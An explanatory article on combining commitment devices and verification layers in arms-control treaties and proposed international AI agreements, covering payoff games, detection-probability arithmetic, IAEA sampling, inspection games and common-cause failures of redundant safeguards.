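# Combining Several Commitment and Verification Mechanisms in International Agreements and Safety Rules

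## Why agreements need commitment devices, and what it means to layer them

Agreements between rivals, such as arms-control treaties, usually rest on several safeguards: a written obligation, a way to check that each side keeps to it, and a consequence for a side that does not. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or unattractive, for instance by penalising it. Verification is checking whether a party keeps to the agreed rules. A layer is a distinct source of assurance or constraint, such as a satellite programme, an inspection team or a threatened sanction. Negotiators add layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

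Most experience with such combinations comes from arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent and less expensive to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of how adversaries design arms control agreements, counts about 225 since 1713, so they are only somewhat more common than wars between states. Governments that want to restrain the development of advanced AI face much the same problem, and much of the recent writing on combining safeguards is about AI.

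### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both spend heavily on missiles. Both would be better off if they stopped at an agreed number, but each would do better still if it kept building in secret while the other stopped. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only each state's ranking of the outcomes matters.

| | B restrains | B cheats |
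|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by showing restraint and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by cheating. Either way, A does better by cheating, and the same holds for B. So both cheat and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

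A promise alone changes none of these numbers. A may mean its promise when it signs, yet find a year later that it would gain from building in secret. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on A's promise. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the players in this game already have complete information, so more talk and better mutual understanding do not help. The players cannot make their promises credible, which social scientists call a commitment problem.

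Real rivals deal with each other for years, which helps somewhat, because A may hold back today so that B keeps holding back tomorrow. But this works only if B notices what A does. Vaynman stresses that states can often develop new military capabilities in secret. A state that wrongly expects restraint and fails to match its adversary may lose more than it would have spent on arms. In the table, that loss is the gap between 2 and 1.

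Vaynman argues that two governments that already expect each other to hold back can do so informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. Commitment devices matter most to states that see a benefit in restraint but do not trust each other to hold back.

### From declaration to response

Verification tells B what A has done, but it does not penalise A or stop a violation. *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008), the report of a panel of government experts, defines it as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (United Nations, 2023) adopts a similar working definition for nuclear disarmament and gives the assessment of compliance as the primary purpose. Enforcement starts after that assessment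 and consists of penalising the violator or stopping the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that different bodies do the two jobs in nuclear non-proliferation: the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

Suppose A and B agree to keep no more than 500 missile launchers each, and A hides 40 more in a warehouse complex.

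1. **Declaration.** A reports its holdings: 500 launchers at named bases. Every line of the report is correct, but the report is incomplete. An inspector who visits the named bases will count exactly 500.
2. **Monitoring.** B's satellites photograph heavy transporters entering the complex. They cannot see through the roof.
3. **Finding.** B has to decide what the photographs mean, since the transporters may have carried something harmless. For ambiguous evidence of this sort Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of steps, beginning with a request for clarification and going on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to the suspect activity and partial penalties. A may refuse to let anyone in. An agreement can treat that refusal as a breach in its own right, so that stonewalling does not become a safe strategy.
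4. **Response.** B now believes that A has 540 launchers and must do something about it.

The third step, the finding, is partly political. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs panel left the final judgement on compliance to the states themselves, even where an international body carries out the inspections. It also distinguished deliberate breaches from inadvertent ones. If A's officials had misread the counting rule, advice and technical help might be enough.

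Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his contemporaries neglected the fourth step. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that "detecting violations is not enough", because a government that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction will cheat anyway. Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. B can restore the balance by building 40 launchers of its own. This is a weak deterrent, since A loses nothing if B finds out and gains if B does not; Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Or B can abandon restraint and build well beyond 540, which might leave A worse off than if it had kept its word. Iklé expected the second response to deter better but doubted that governments would pay for it. In an earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*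 (1960), he also weighed the reaction of world opinion and the political reaction of the injured country. It takes a separate calculation to work out how likely detection must be, and how heavy the consequence, before cheating is no longer worthwhile.

The UN panel wanted violations detected early enough for the other parties to bring the violator back into compliance or counter the threat, and so deny it the benefit of the breach. If B learns about the warehouse only after A has used the extra launchers to win a crisis, it is too late to deny A that benefit.

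### Removing an option or changing its price

Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment device "hard" if it removes an option and "soft" if it leaves every option open but makes some less attractive, as a fine does. The standard example of a hard device is an invading general who burns the boats so that the army cannot retreat. In the payoff table, a hard device deletes the row in which A cheats, while a soft one lowers A's payoff from cheating from 4 to below 3.

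Schelling used the phrase "tying hands" to describe how a state makes its word credible by making it impossible, or too damaging, to go back on. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the practice to ancient Greek cities, which swore oaths and exchanged hostages to back their agreements, but disputes that modern states often tie their hands. Governments fear being drawn into the wrong war, so they preserve the option to stay out. By Reiter's account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a signatory stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Reiter finds that governments prefer to "sink costs", meaning that they spend resources up front to show they are serious but remain free to choose what to do later.

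Reiter's evidence concerns promises to fight, and the book leaves open where the balance lies in other fields. But promises of restraint carry a comparable danger. A state that can no longer build missiles is left with a payoff of 1 if its rival turns out to have cheated. Rivals would therefore probably favour devices that change payoffs and leave a way out, and accept hard ones mainly when both sides bind themselves at the same time.

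New technology may shift this balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers security hardware that states would add to the chips in their AI data centres. The hardware could either just help each state prove that it follows the rules, with any retaliation handled through other channels, or enforce the rules directly. Because a chip that blocks a prohibited job verifies and enforces at the same time, Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action.

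### Who binds whom, and on what condition

Devices also differ in who has to agree to them. A state can adopt a unilateral device on its own, for example by scrapping a production line. A multilateral device, such as a treaty, takes effect only when several parties consent. Either kind can be unconditional ("we will not build") or conditional ("we will not build as long as you do not").

Making a commitment conditional matters a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A binds itself unconditionally to restrain and everyone believes it. B still gets 4 by cheating and 3 by restraining, so B cheats, and A gets the worst payoff in the table. If A can instead bind itself to restrain if and only if B restrains, B gets 3 by restraining and 2 by cheating, so B restrains. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as the way out of the dilemma, but add that conditional commitments are usually much harder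 to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they tie a party to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Several unilateral conditional promises can also form a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states promise the same.

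Rivals face a further difficulty when they cannot observe each other's conduct. If A cannot tell whether B has shown restraint, A cannot act on the condition "if and only if you do" and is back to guessing. This is the main reason arms agreements so often pair a promise with verification.

### The main families and their weaknesses

| Family | How it works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | A treaty states the rule and puts each party's reputation behind it | No authority above states compels them to obey; loose wording or an exit clause offers a way out |
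| Monitoring | Satellites, sensors or inspectors raise the chance that others discover a breach | It misses what it does not look at, costs money, can expose secrets, and punishes nobody |
| Penalty | Sanctions, renewed arming or lost benefits make a discovered breach expensive | Those who punish bear costs too and may not want to act |
| Deposit or hostage | A party hands over something valuable and forfeits it by breaking its word | The holder may abuse it; a small deposit does not outweigh a large gain |
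| Third-party guarantee | An outside state or organisation promises to act against a violator | The guarantor has interests of its own and may stay out |
| Irreversible step | A party destroys or gives up the means of cheating | It cannot recover them quickly if its rival cheats, and it may have kept some in reserve |

Arrangements often belong to more than one family. Reputation, for instance, also works as a deposit, because a state can use its good name to borrow and trade, and risks losing that name if it cheats. The deposit's value depends on how well others remember cheating, and Iklé doubted that they remember it well.

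Penalties and guarantees both work less well as the number of parties grows. Roberts observes that in a treaty with many members, one member's cheating may threaten only its neighbours, and the rest have little reason to help punish it. Governments may also dispute the evidence, because they sincerely doubt the intelligence the accuser presents or because arguing about it is more convenient than joining sanctions.

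### Three meanings of layering

People who recommend a layered agreement may have any of three different things in mind, and each strengthens the agreement in a different way.

Layering can mean putting several checks on the same way of cheating. At A's declared bases, satellites might count launchers while inspectors count them on the ground and whistleblowers report any that commanders have moved out of sight. If the satellites miss an extra launcher, the inspectors may still find it. Engineers call this redundancy. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" for AI agreements that are meant to work this way, including security features in chips, devices attached to chips and interviews with staff. They use "layer" strictly, to mean a set of similar mechanisms that could verify the whole agreement on its own. In the looser and more common usage, satellites alone count as a layer.

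Layering can also mean using different checks for different routes to cheating. Extra inspectors at the declared bases will not find the warehouse, however many there are. Finding it takes another kind of search, and a third kind would be necessary if A could buy launchers abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly divide the policing of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations inside monitored data centres, making sure that newly made chips go to such centres, and finding chips that someone has already hidden. From eight published proposals, they list fifteen types of measure for the first task, eleven for the second and eight for the third. A cheater will look for the least guarded route, so Baker and colleagues treat the overall chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance of catching it on that route. By that reasoning, a sixteenth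 type of measure inside the monitored centres would add little while hidden chips remain hard to find.

In its third meaning, layering combines devices that do different jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten identify three components of an AI agreement: the rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical mechanisms that check and enforce compliance. They analyse only the last. These layers cannot replace one another. Better satellites do not make up for a Security Council that will not act, and a severe penalty does not deter anyone who is sure their violation will go undetected. The UN panel likewise wrote that verification deters only if there are "clear and assured consequences" for a breach.

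Layering can combine imperfect safeguards into a good one. The UN panel concluded from experience that a "multilayered approach" helps to overcome the limits of single tools, and the UN Disarmament Commission had already written in 1988 that adequate verification requires different techniques. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that many of the mechanisms available for AI fall short alone but could form an effective regime together. But one flaw or event may disable several layers at once, and a new layer may bring a new vulnerability, such as a monitoring device that the other side can tamper with or use for spying. Layers also cost money and expose secrets, and Vaynman warns that an agreement that reveals too much can leave a state worse off than no agreement.

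## How detection chances combine across layers

Suppose that state A parks extra launchers at one of its declared bases, where state B relies on three layers of detection: satellites, inspectors and informants. Each has a 50% chance of discovering the launchers in time for B to respond. B fails to detect them in time only if all three layers miss them. The satellites miss them half the time, the inspectors also miss them in half of those cases, and the informants miss them in half of the cases that remain. The probability that all three miss is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so B detects the violation in time with a probability of 0.875.

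More generally, let n layers watch the same cheating route, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be their separate chances of detecting a violation. The detection probability for that route is

D = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This formula assumes that the layers are independent, so a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely; that one discovery is enough for B to act; and that no layer raises a false alarm. If the layers are not independent, D is usually lower than the value the formula gives.

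Each new layer catches a share of the violations that the others miss, so returns diminish. If each layer has a 0.5 chance of catching a violation the others miss, the combined chance of detection, D, is 0.5 with one layer, 0.75 with two, 0.875 with three and about 0.94 with four.

### Checking a sample

The same arithmetic applies when A hides several items and B can check only some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines the chance that inspectors select a falsified item with the chance that their measurement then identifies it as falsified. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, applies this approach to a proposed fleet of inspection satellites that would shine a photon beam at other satellites to find hidden nuclear warheads. If the fleet examines a random 10% of a large constellation and recognises a warhead 90% of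 the time, the chance of detecting a single hidden warhead is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a state hides five, the chance of detecting at least one is about 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38%.

Huber suggests that this risk may be enough to deter a violator, though deterrence also depends on what the violator stands to lose. The same inspection is weaker as proof of compliance, because if it finds nothing, the other parties can be only 43% confident that no more than five warheads are in orbit.

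The IAEA uses the formula in reverse to decide how many items to check. If a store holds N items, a diverter must falsify k of them to obtain enough material, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing all k, then the sample size is approximately

n = N(1 − β^(1/k))

If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter who empties containers must empty four to get 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Inspectors must check 44 containers to have a 0.9 probability of selecting at least one of the four emptied ones, 16 for a probability of 0.5, and 6 for 0.2. These three probabilities are the IAEA's usual high, medium and low verification levels.

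The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens an emptied container will notice the loss. A diverter can make the loss harder to notice by taking a little plutonium from each of many containers. Inspectors are then more likely to pick a container with plutonium missing, but less likely to notice the loss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among measurement methods of different precision, and makes only as many of the most precise measurements as the chosen verification level requires.

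### The least watched route

Now suppose A has two ways to cheat instead of one. It can misuse declared bases, where B's three layers give D = 0.875, or keep launchers at hidden sites, where B has a single layer with a detection probability of 0.3. If both routes serve A equally well and A knows roughly how closely B watches each, A will choose the hidden sites. B's chance of catching A is therefore 0.3, however good its layers are at the declared bases.

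B can afford one more layer of 0.5 and must decide where to put it.

| B's choice | D at declared sites | D at hidden sites | Lowest D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new layer | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New layer at declared sites | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New layer at hidden sites | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The new layer adds nothing useful at the declared sites, but at the hidden sites it more than doubles the regime's strength, raising D to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. B would have to add three such layers at the hidden sites before the declared sites became the easier place to cheat.

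Baker and colleagues apply this rule to AI agreements and call the verification task with the lowest detection probability the regime's "weak link". The rule assumes a rational cheater who wants above all to avoid being caught. They acknowledge that a cheater might accept a greater risk if the safer route were very expensive. A cheater who misjudges B's layers might also choose a riskier route by mistake, so B has some reason to keep its detection chances secret.

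Baker and colleagues caution that small violations spread over several routes can together exceed an agreement's limit even if none does alone. Suppose an agreement covers any use of 10,000 or more AI chips, and A secretly uses 6,000 at declared data centres and 6,000 at a hidden one. As a buffer, they suggest that B could look for violations half as large on each route. With a limit of 5,000 per route, A cannot reach 10,000 over two routes without hitting the limit on at least one. But B then has to find smaller violations, and they warn that it may be hard to tell these from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

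Splitting a violation can help or hurt the cheater. If A divides its extra launchers between declared and hidden sites, and each half is as easy to find as the whole would have been, B's chance of finding at least one half is 1 − 0.125 × 0.7, or about 0.91, compared with 0.3 if A used hidden sites alone. But if each half has only a 0.1 chance of discovery, B's overall chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so A is better off splitting. The IAEA guards against a similar tactic, "protracted diversion", in which a state removes nuclear material in many small amounts. Its analysts track both the amount of material unaccounted for in each period and the running total.

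A route that takes several steps gives B several chances to detect it. The IAEA describes one path to a bomb in which a state diverts spent reactor fuel from a declared stock, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. If inspectors have independent chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of detecting these three steps, D for the whole path is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the best-watched step alone.

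Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar link between routes in AI agreements. If the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, a hidden data centre can use only chips that its owner hid before the agreement began. They still expect the search for hidden chips to break down first. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let a violator use fewer chips, hidden data centres become harder to find, but inspectors can still check each chip inside monitored centres.

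### False alarms

Real layers sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose each of B's three layers at the declared bases still detects half of all violations, but also has a 5% chance each year of raising an alarm while A is complying. B must decide how many alarms it needs before it acts.

| B acts on | Detection probability | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 87.5% | 14.3% |
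| At least two of three | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is 1 − 0.95³, the chance that at least one of three layers raises a false alarm. For the second row, B adds the chance that exactly two layers raise an alarm to the chance that all three do. These figures assume that false alarms in different layers are independent. If unusual but harmless construction work confuses both the satellites and the informants, requiring two alarms gives less protection against false alarms.

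If each layer detects 50% of violations, the two-of-three rule also detects 50%, so B's two extra layers only reduce false alarms, from 5% to 0.7%. Better layers would let B detect more violations as well. If each layer detected 90%, the two-of-three rule would detect 97%.

How much B can infer from an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a state in A's position cheats in one year out of twenty. If B acts on any single alarm, only about 24% of the alarms it acts on point to a real violation, because compliant years are so much more frequent. Under the two-of-three rule, the share is about 78%. A government that has to persuade allies to impose sanctions would much prefer 78%, but the two-of-three rule misses half of all violations, while acting on any single alarm misses an eighth.

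False alarms also accumulate across sites. If B applies the any-one rule separately to 20 compliant bases, it has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The IAEA chooses a false-alarm probability before it runs statistical tests on nuclear accounts. It generally chooses a low value, such as 1%, because its staff must investigate every discrepancy.

### Cheap layers that trigger expensive ones

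B can often avoid having to accept either many false alarms or many missed violations by using its layers in sequence. For example, a cheap satellite survey of 200 sites might detect 90% of violations but also flag 5% of compliant sites. An on-site inspection costs far more, but it detects 95% of violations and produces a false accusation at only 1% of compliant sites. If all 200 sites are compliant and B inspects only the flagged ones, it makes about 10 visits instead of 200. The chance of a false accusation at any given site falls to 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000.

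The drawback is that both layers have to detect a violation, so B catches 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of violations, fewer than either layer would catch alone. Inspectors never visit a site where the survey missed a violation, so they can't correct the miss. It therefore makes sense to make the survey, the cheaper layer, oversensitive. If B lowered the survey's threshold so that it detected 98% of violations and flagged 15% of compliant sites, B would make about 30 visits and catch 93% of violations.

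Huber proposes checking satellites in two stages. The first pass has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per satellite, which would produce at most about ten false alarms among the 7,852 Starlink satellites in the study's test case. An inspection satellite would then return to within about half a kilometre of each suspect and measure the gamma rays that fission leaves behind. This second check uses a different physical signal, since repeating the first measurement might repeat its mistakes.

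### Detection in time

Only timely discoveries count towards D. If B's informants usually report too late, B should leave them out of the calculation, and its chance of detection at the declared bases drops from 0.875 to 0.75.

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal once a year and never overlook a shortage. If the date is fixed and known, a diverter can act the day after they leave and have almost a year to finish. If the date is random and secret, the chance that a visit falls within the ten days after the diversion is 10 in 365, or less than 3%. With one visit on a random day in each month, the chance rises to about a third.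 The same monthly visits would almost certainly catch a diversion of irradiated fuel that took the full three months to convert.

Seals and cameras that work continuously can shorten the delay, especially if they send their data to headquarters. Voting rules and second inspections lengthen it. Waiting for a second alarm may give B a stronger case but leave it too little time to act.

Repeated inspections before the deadline raise the detection probability just as extra layers do, if the errors in each inspection are independent. Three monthly inspections, each with a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation, would then have a 0.875 chance of detecting it at least once. The IAEA distinguishes random measurement errors, which repetition reduces, from systematic errors, which repetition does not reduce. A badly calibrated scale will be wrong in the same direction every month, so a shortage that it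 hides on the first visit will probably stay hidden on the third.

### Spreading a limited inspection budget

The calculations above treat each layer's detection probability as fixed. In practice, B decides where and when to send its inspectors, and A tries to anticipate B. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation study, modelled the problem as a game. An inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Unlike a factory's quality controller, the inspector faces an opponent who may tamper with the sample's contents. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) likewise treats inspection as an extension of the ordinary statistical test.

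The smallest version of Dresher's game has two periods. B can inspect in only one of them, and A wants to violate once. An undetected violation is worth 1 to A, a detected one is worth −1, and compliance is worth 0. A can see whether B has already used its inspection, and B always detects a violation in a period it inspects. The table gives A's expected gain for different probabilities that B inspects in the first period.

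| Chance that B inspects first period | A violates at once | A waits | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If B's plan is predictable, A can violate without being caught. A waits for the second period if B always inspects in the first, and violates immediately if B always saves the inspection. Deciding by coin toss is better for B, but A still does better by waiting, because half the time B has no inspection left in the second period. B does best to inspect in the first period with a probability of one third, which gives A the same expected gain whatever it does. An unused inspection is valuable because it deters A while B still has it.

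von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved the game for any number of periods and inspections, and also allowed several violations of different value. With one inspection over twelve months and the same payoffs, B should choose each of the first eleven months with a probability of 1/13 and the last with a probability of 2/13. A's expected gain from a single intended violation is then about 0.85. With three inspections it falls to 0.55, and with six to 0.18. If detection merely stops A and carries no further penalty, B should make every possible set of months equally likely.

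B's best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain and how severe the penalty is. B does not need to know how many violations A has planned or whether one has already succeeded. This result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what A would have gained from it.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector, B, can do better by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance and committing to them, for instance by letting a roulette wheel decide. In his version, detection hurts both sides, because a violation means that the inspection regime has failed. At B's best probabilities, the inspected party, A, gains nothing by violating while inspections remain, and if B makes inspection very slightly more likely, A strictly prefers to wait. So A complies until B runs out of inspections, and then cheats. A fixed quota is therefore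 a weakness if A can count the inspections. Von Stengel suggests that the treaty instead set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomising device to pick the dates.

In Dresher's model, the inspector never overlooks a violation during a visit. According to *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), game theorists who studied the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s partly dropped that assumption by allowing for missed violations and false alarms. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) allow for missed violations and ask how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time between two parties. The best division depends on how quickly extra effort raises the chance of detection.

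Suppose a full inspection team is certain to detect a violation. If half a team still detects 70% of violations, B should send half to each party, since sending the whole team to one party at random gives each only a 50% chance of a visit. But if half a team detects only 25%, perhaps because the site is too large for it to search properly, B should keep the team together and choose the party at random. Avenhaus and Kilgour also find that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste much of it. A treaty that guaranteed every member the same number of inspection days might waste effort in this way.

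B should more often visit the sites where violations are harder to detect. Suppose one team can visit one of two sites, and detects a violation with a probability of 0.9 at an open airfield but only 0.45 in a tunnel complex. If the two sites are equally useful to A, B should visit the airfield a third of the time and the tunnels two thirds. A then faces a 0.3 chance of detection at either site. If B visited both equally often, the chance of detection in the tunnels would be only 0.225, and A would commit its violation there.

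Some targets take so many resources to reach that they should be checked another way. In Huber's simulation, inspecting the whole Starlink constellation in five years takes 69 inspection satellites, 11 of which are needed for just 67 targets in hard-to-reach orbits. Huber proposes checking those targets by other means, such as inspections on the ground. The substitute must detect violations about as well as the satellites would, or violations will be least likely to be detected in those orbits.

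The IAEA combines randomly timed inspections with operator declarations at plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators submit production data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. The operator has already filed its figures when inspectors announce a visit, so it cannot adjust them. The method also counters "borrowing", in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. Without this method, the IAEA may have to inspect both plants at almost the same time.

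## When layers fail together

The detection probability of 0.875 at state A's declared bases holds only if satellites, inspectors and informants miss launchers independently of one another. Suppose A has a spy in state B's intelligence service who passes on the satellites' timetable, the inspectors' travel plans and the informants' names. A can then hide the extra launchers whenever a satellite or an inspector is due, and arrest the informants. All three layers miss the launchers, and a fourth run by the same service would probably miss them too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several layers at once.

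James Reason of the University of Manchester introduced the best-known model of layered safety, the Swiss cheese model, in 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes that shift and change size, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are momentary, such as a navigator's mistake. Others are latent and may go unnoticed for months, such as two drugs in similar packaging on the same pharmacy shelf. Every extra slice helps if the holes fall at random, because they rarely line up, but extra slices add no protection if one cause puts a hole in the same place in every slice.

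### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to put a number on the problem. It splits a layer's miss rate, q, into two parts. A fraction β of the misses comes from a cause that blinds every layer at once, and the rest are the layer's own. The chance that all n layers miss a violation is then approximately

M = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each layer misses a tenth of violations, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. The miss rate from the shared cause is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the miss rate from each layer's own causes is 0.09. With three layers, the fraction of violations that all of them miss is M = 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107.

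| Layers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

If B multiplies the three miss rates, it expects to miss one violation in 1,000. It actually misses about one in 93. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps, because the shared part of the miss rate stays at 0.01.

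A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower B's M only from 0.0107 to 0.0101. Halving the shared fraction would lower it to about 0.006. B could also add a layer that the shared cause does not affect. Even if that layer missed half of all violations, making it far less accurate than the fourth layer considered above, it would lower M to about 0.0054.

### Where shared causes come from

Airliners have backups for almost every critical part, and investigators study their failures closely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several cases in which the backups failed together. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided below the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first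 Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle, and its identical backup did the same within milliseconds. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had left oil seals out of all three engines.

Each of these has a counterpart in verification. Weeks of cloud may hide a base from every optical satellite. A quarrel over one inspector may lead the host to expel every inspector. Two sensors may run the same faulty software, and one badly trained team may install every seal at a site.

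A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. US regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part was used so rarely that it could break without anyone noticing. A treaty right to inspect suspicious sites may likewise have stopped working if nobody has exercised it for twenty years. Someone also has to interpret the evidence when layers conflict. If a single office in B's government weighs the satellite photographs, the inspectors' reports and the informants' tips, a mistake there defeats all three.

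Engineers still multiply failure rates, partly because they have few other ways to show that a system is very reliable. Two independent parts that each fail once in 10,000 flights will fail together once in 100 million flights, a rate no laboratory test could confirm. Downer argues that regulators can trust new airliners mainly because they closely resemble old ones with long records. A new verification regime has no such record, so its designers have less evidence to correct them if they multiply wrongly. Before 1982, the aviation industry was so sure that four engines would not all fail that it taught pilots to treat signs of such a failure as an instrument fault.

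*On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) notes that redundant components rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still lowers the chance that the system fails.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

People who work independently can make the same mistakes. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write software to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

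Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

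Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer's arithmetic has limited precision.

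Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the failures had been independent, the group's rate would have been more than 600 times lower. The beta-factor model would be too pessimistic here, however, because no cause affected every program. At most eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. The earlier example has a floor of 0.01 only because the shared cause makes all the layers fail.

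Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and too little testing. They pointed to a UCLA project that removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ, and that the UCLA project had not tested for this. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its research group included one of the critics, John Kelly, yet it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

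This is one side's account of the quarrel, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame everything on careless students. A later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults debatable, though Lyu had been among the critics. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they set, and the programs were short, at about 300 to 1,000 lines. Large language models have since made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

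Coincident failures matter for verification because some violations are hard to find by any method. A deep tunnel hides launchers from satellites, and its length and many side passages may also keep inspectors from finding them. Satellites and inspectors therefore tend to miss the same launchers, even though the two methods have nothing in common technically.

### Landau's case for duplication and Sagan's against

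The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for redundancy in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a flight that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued against administrators who treated any overlap between agencies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his claim that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability, so the cost may be manageable. Without backups, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Overlap also exposes mistakes, because agencies can compare their results.

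After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards can make a site less secure because of common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

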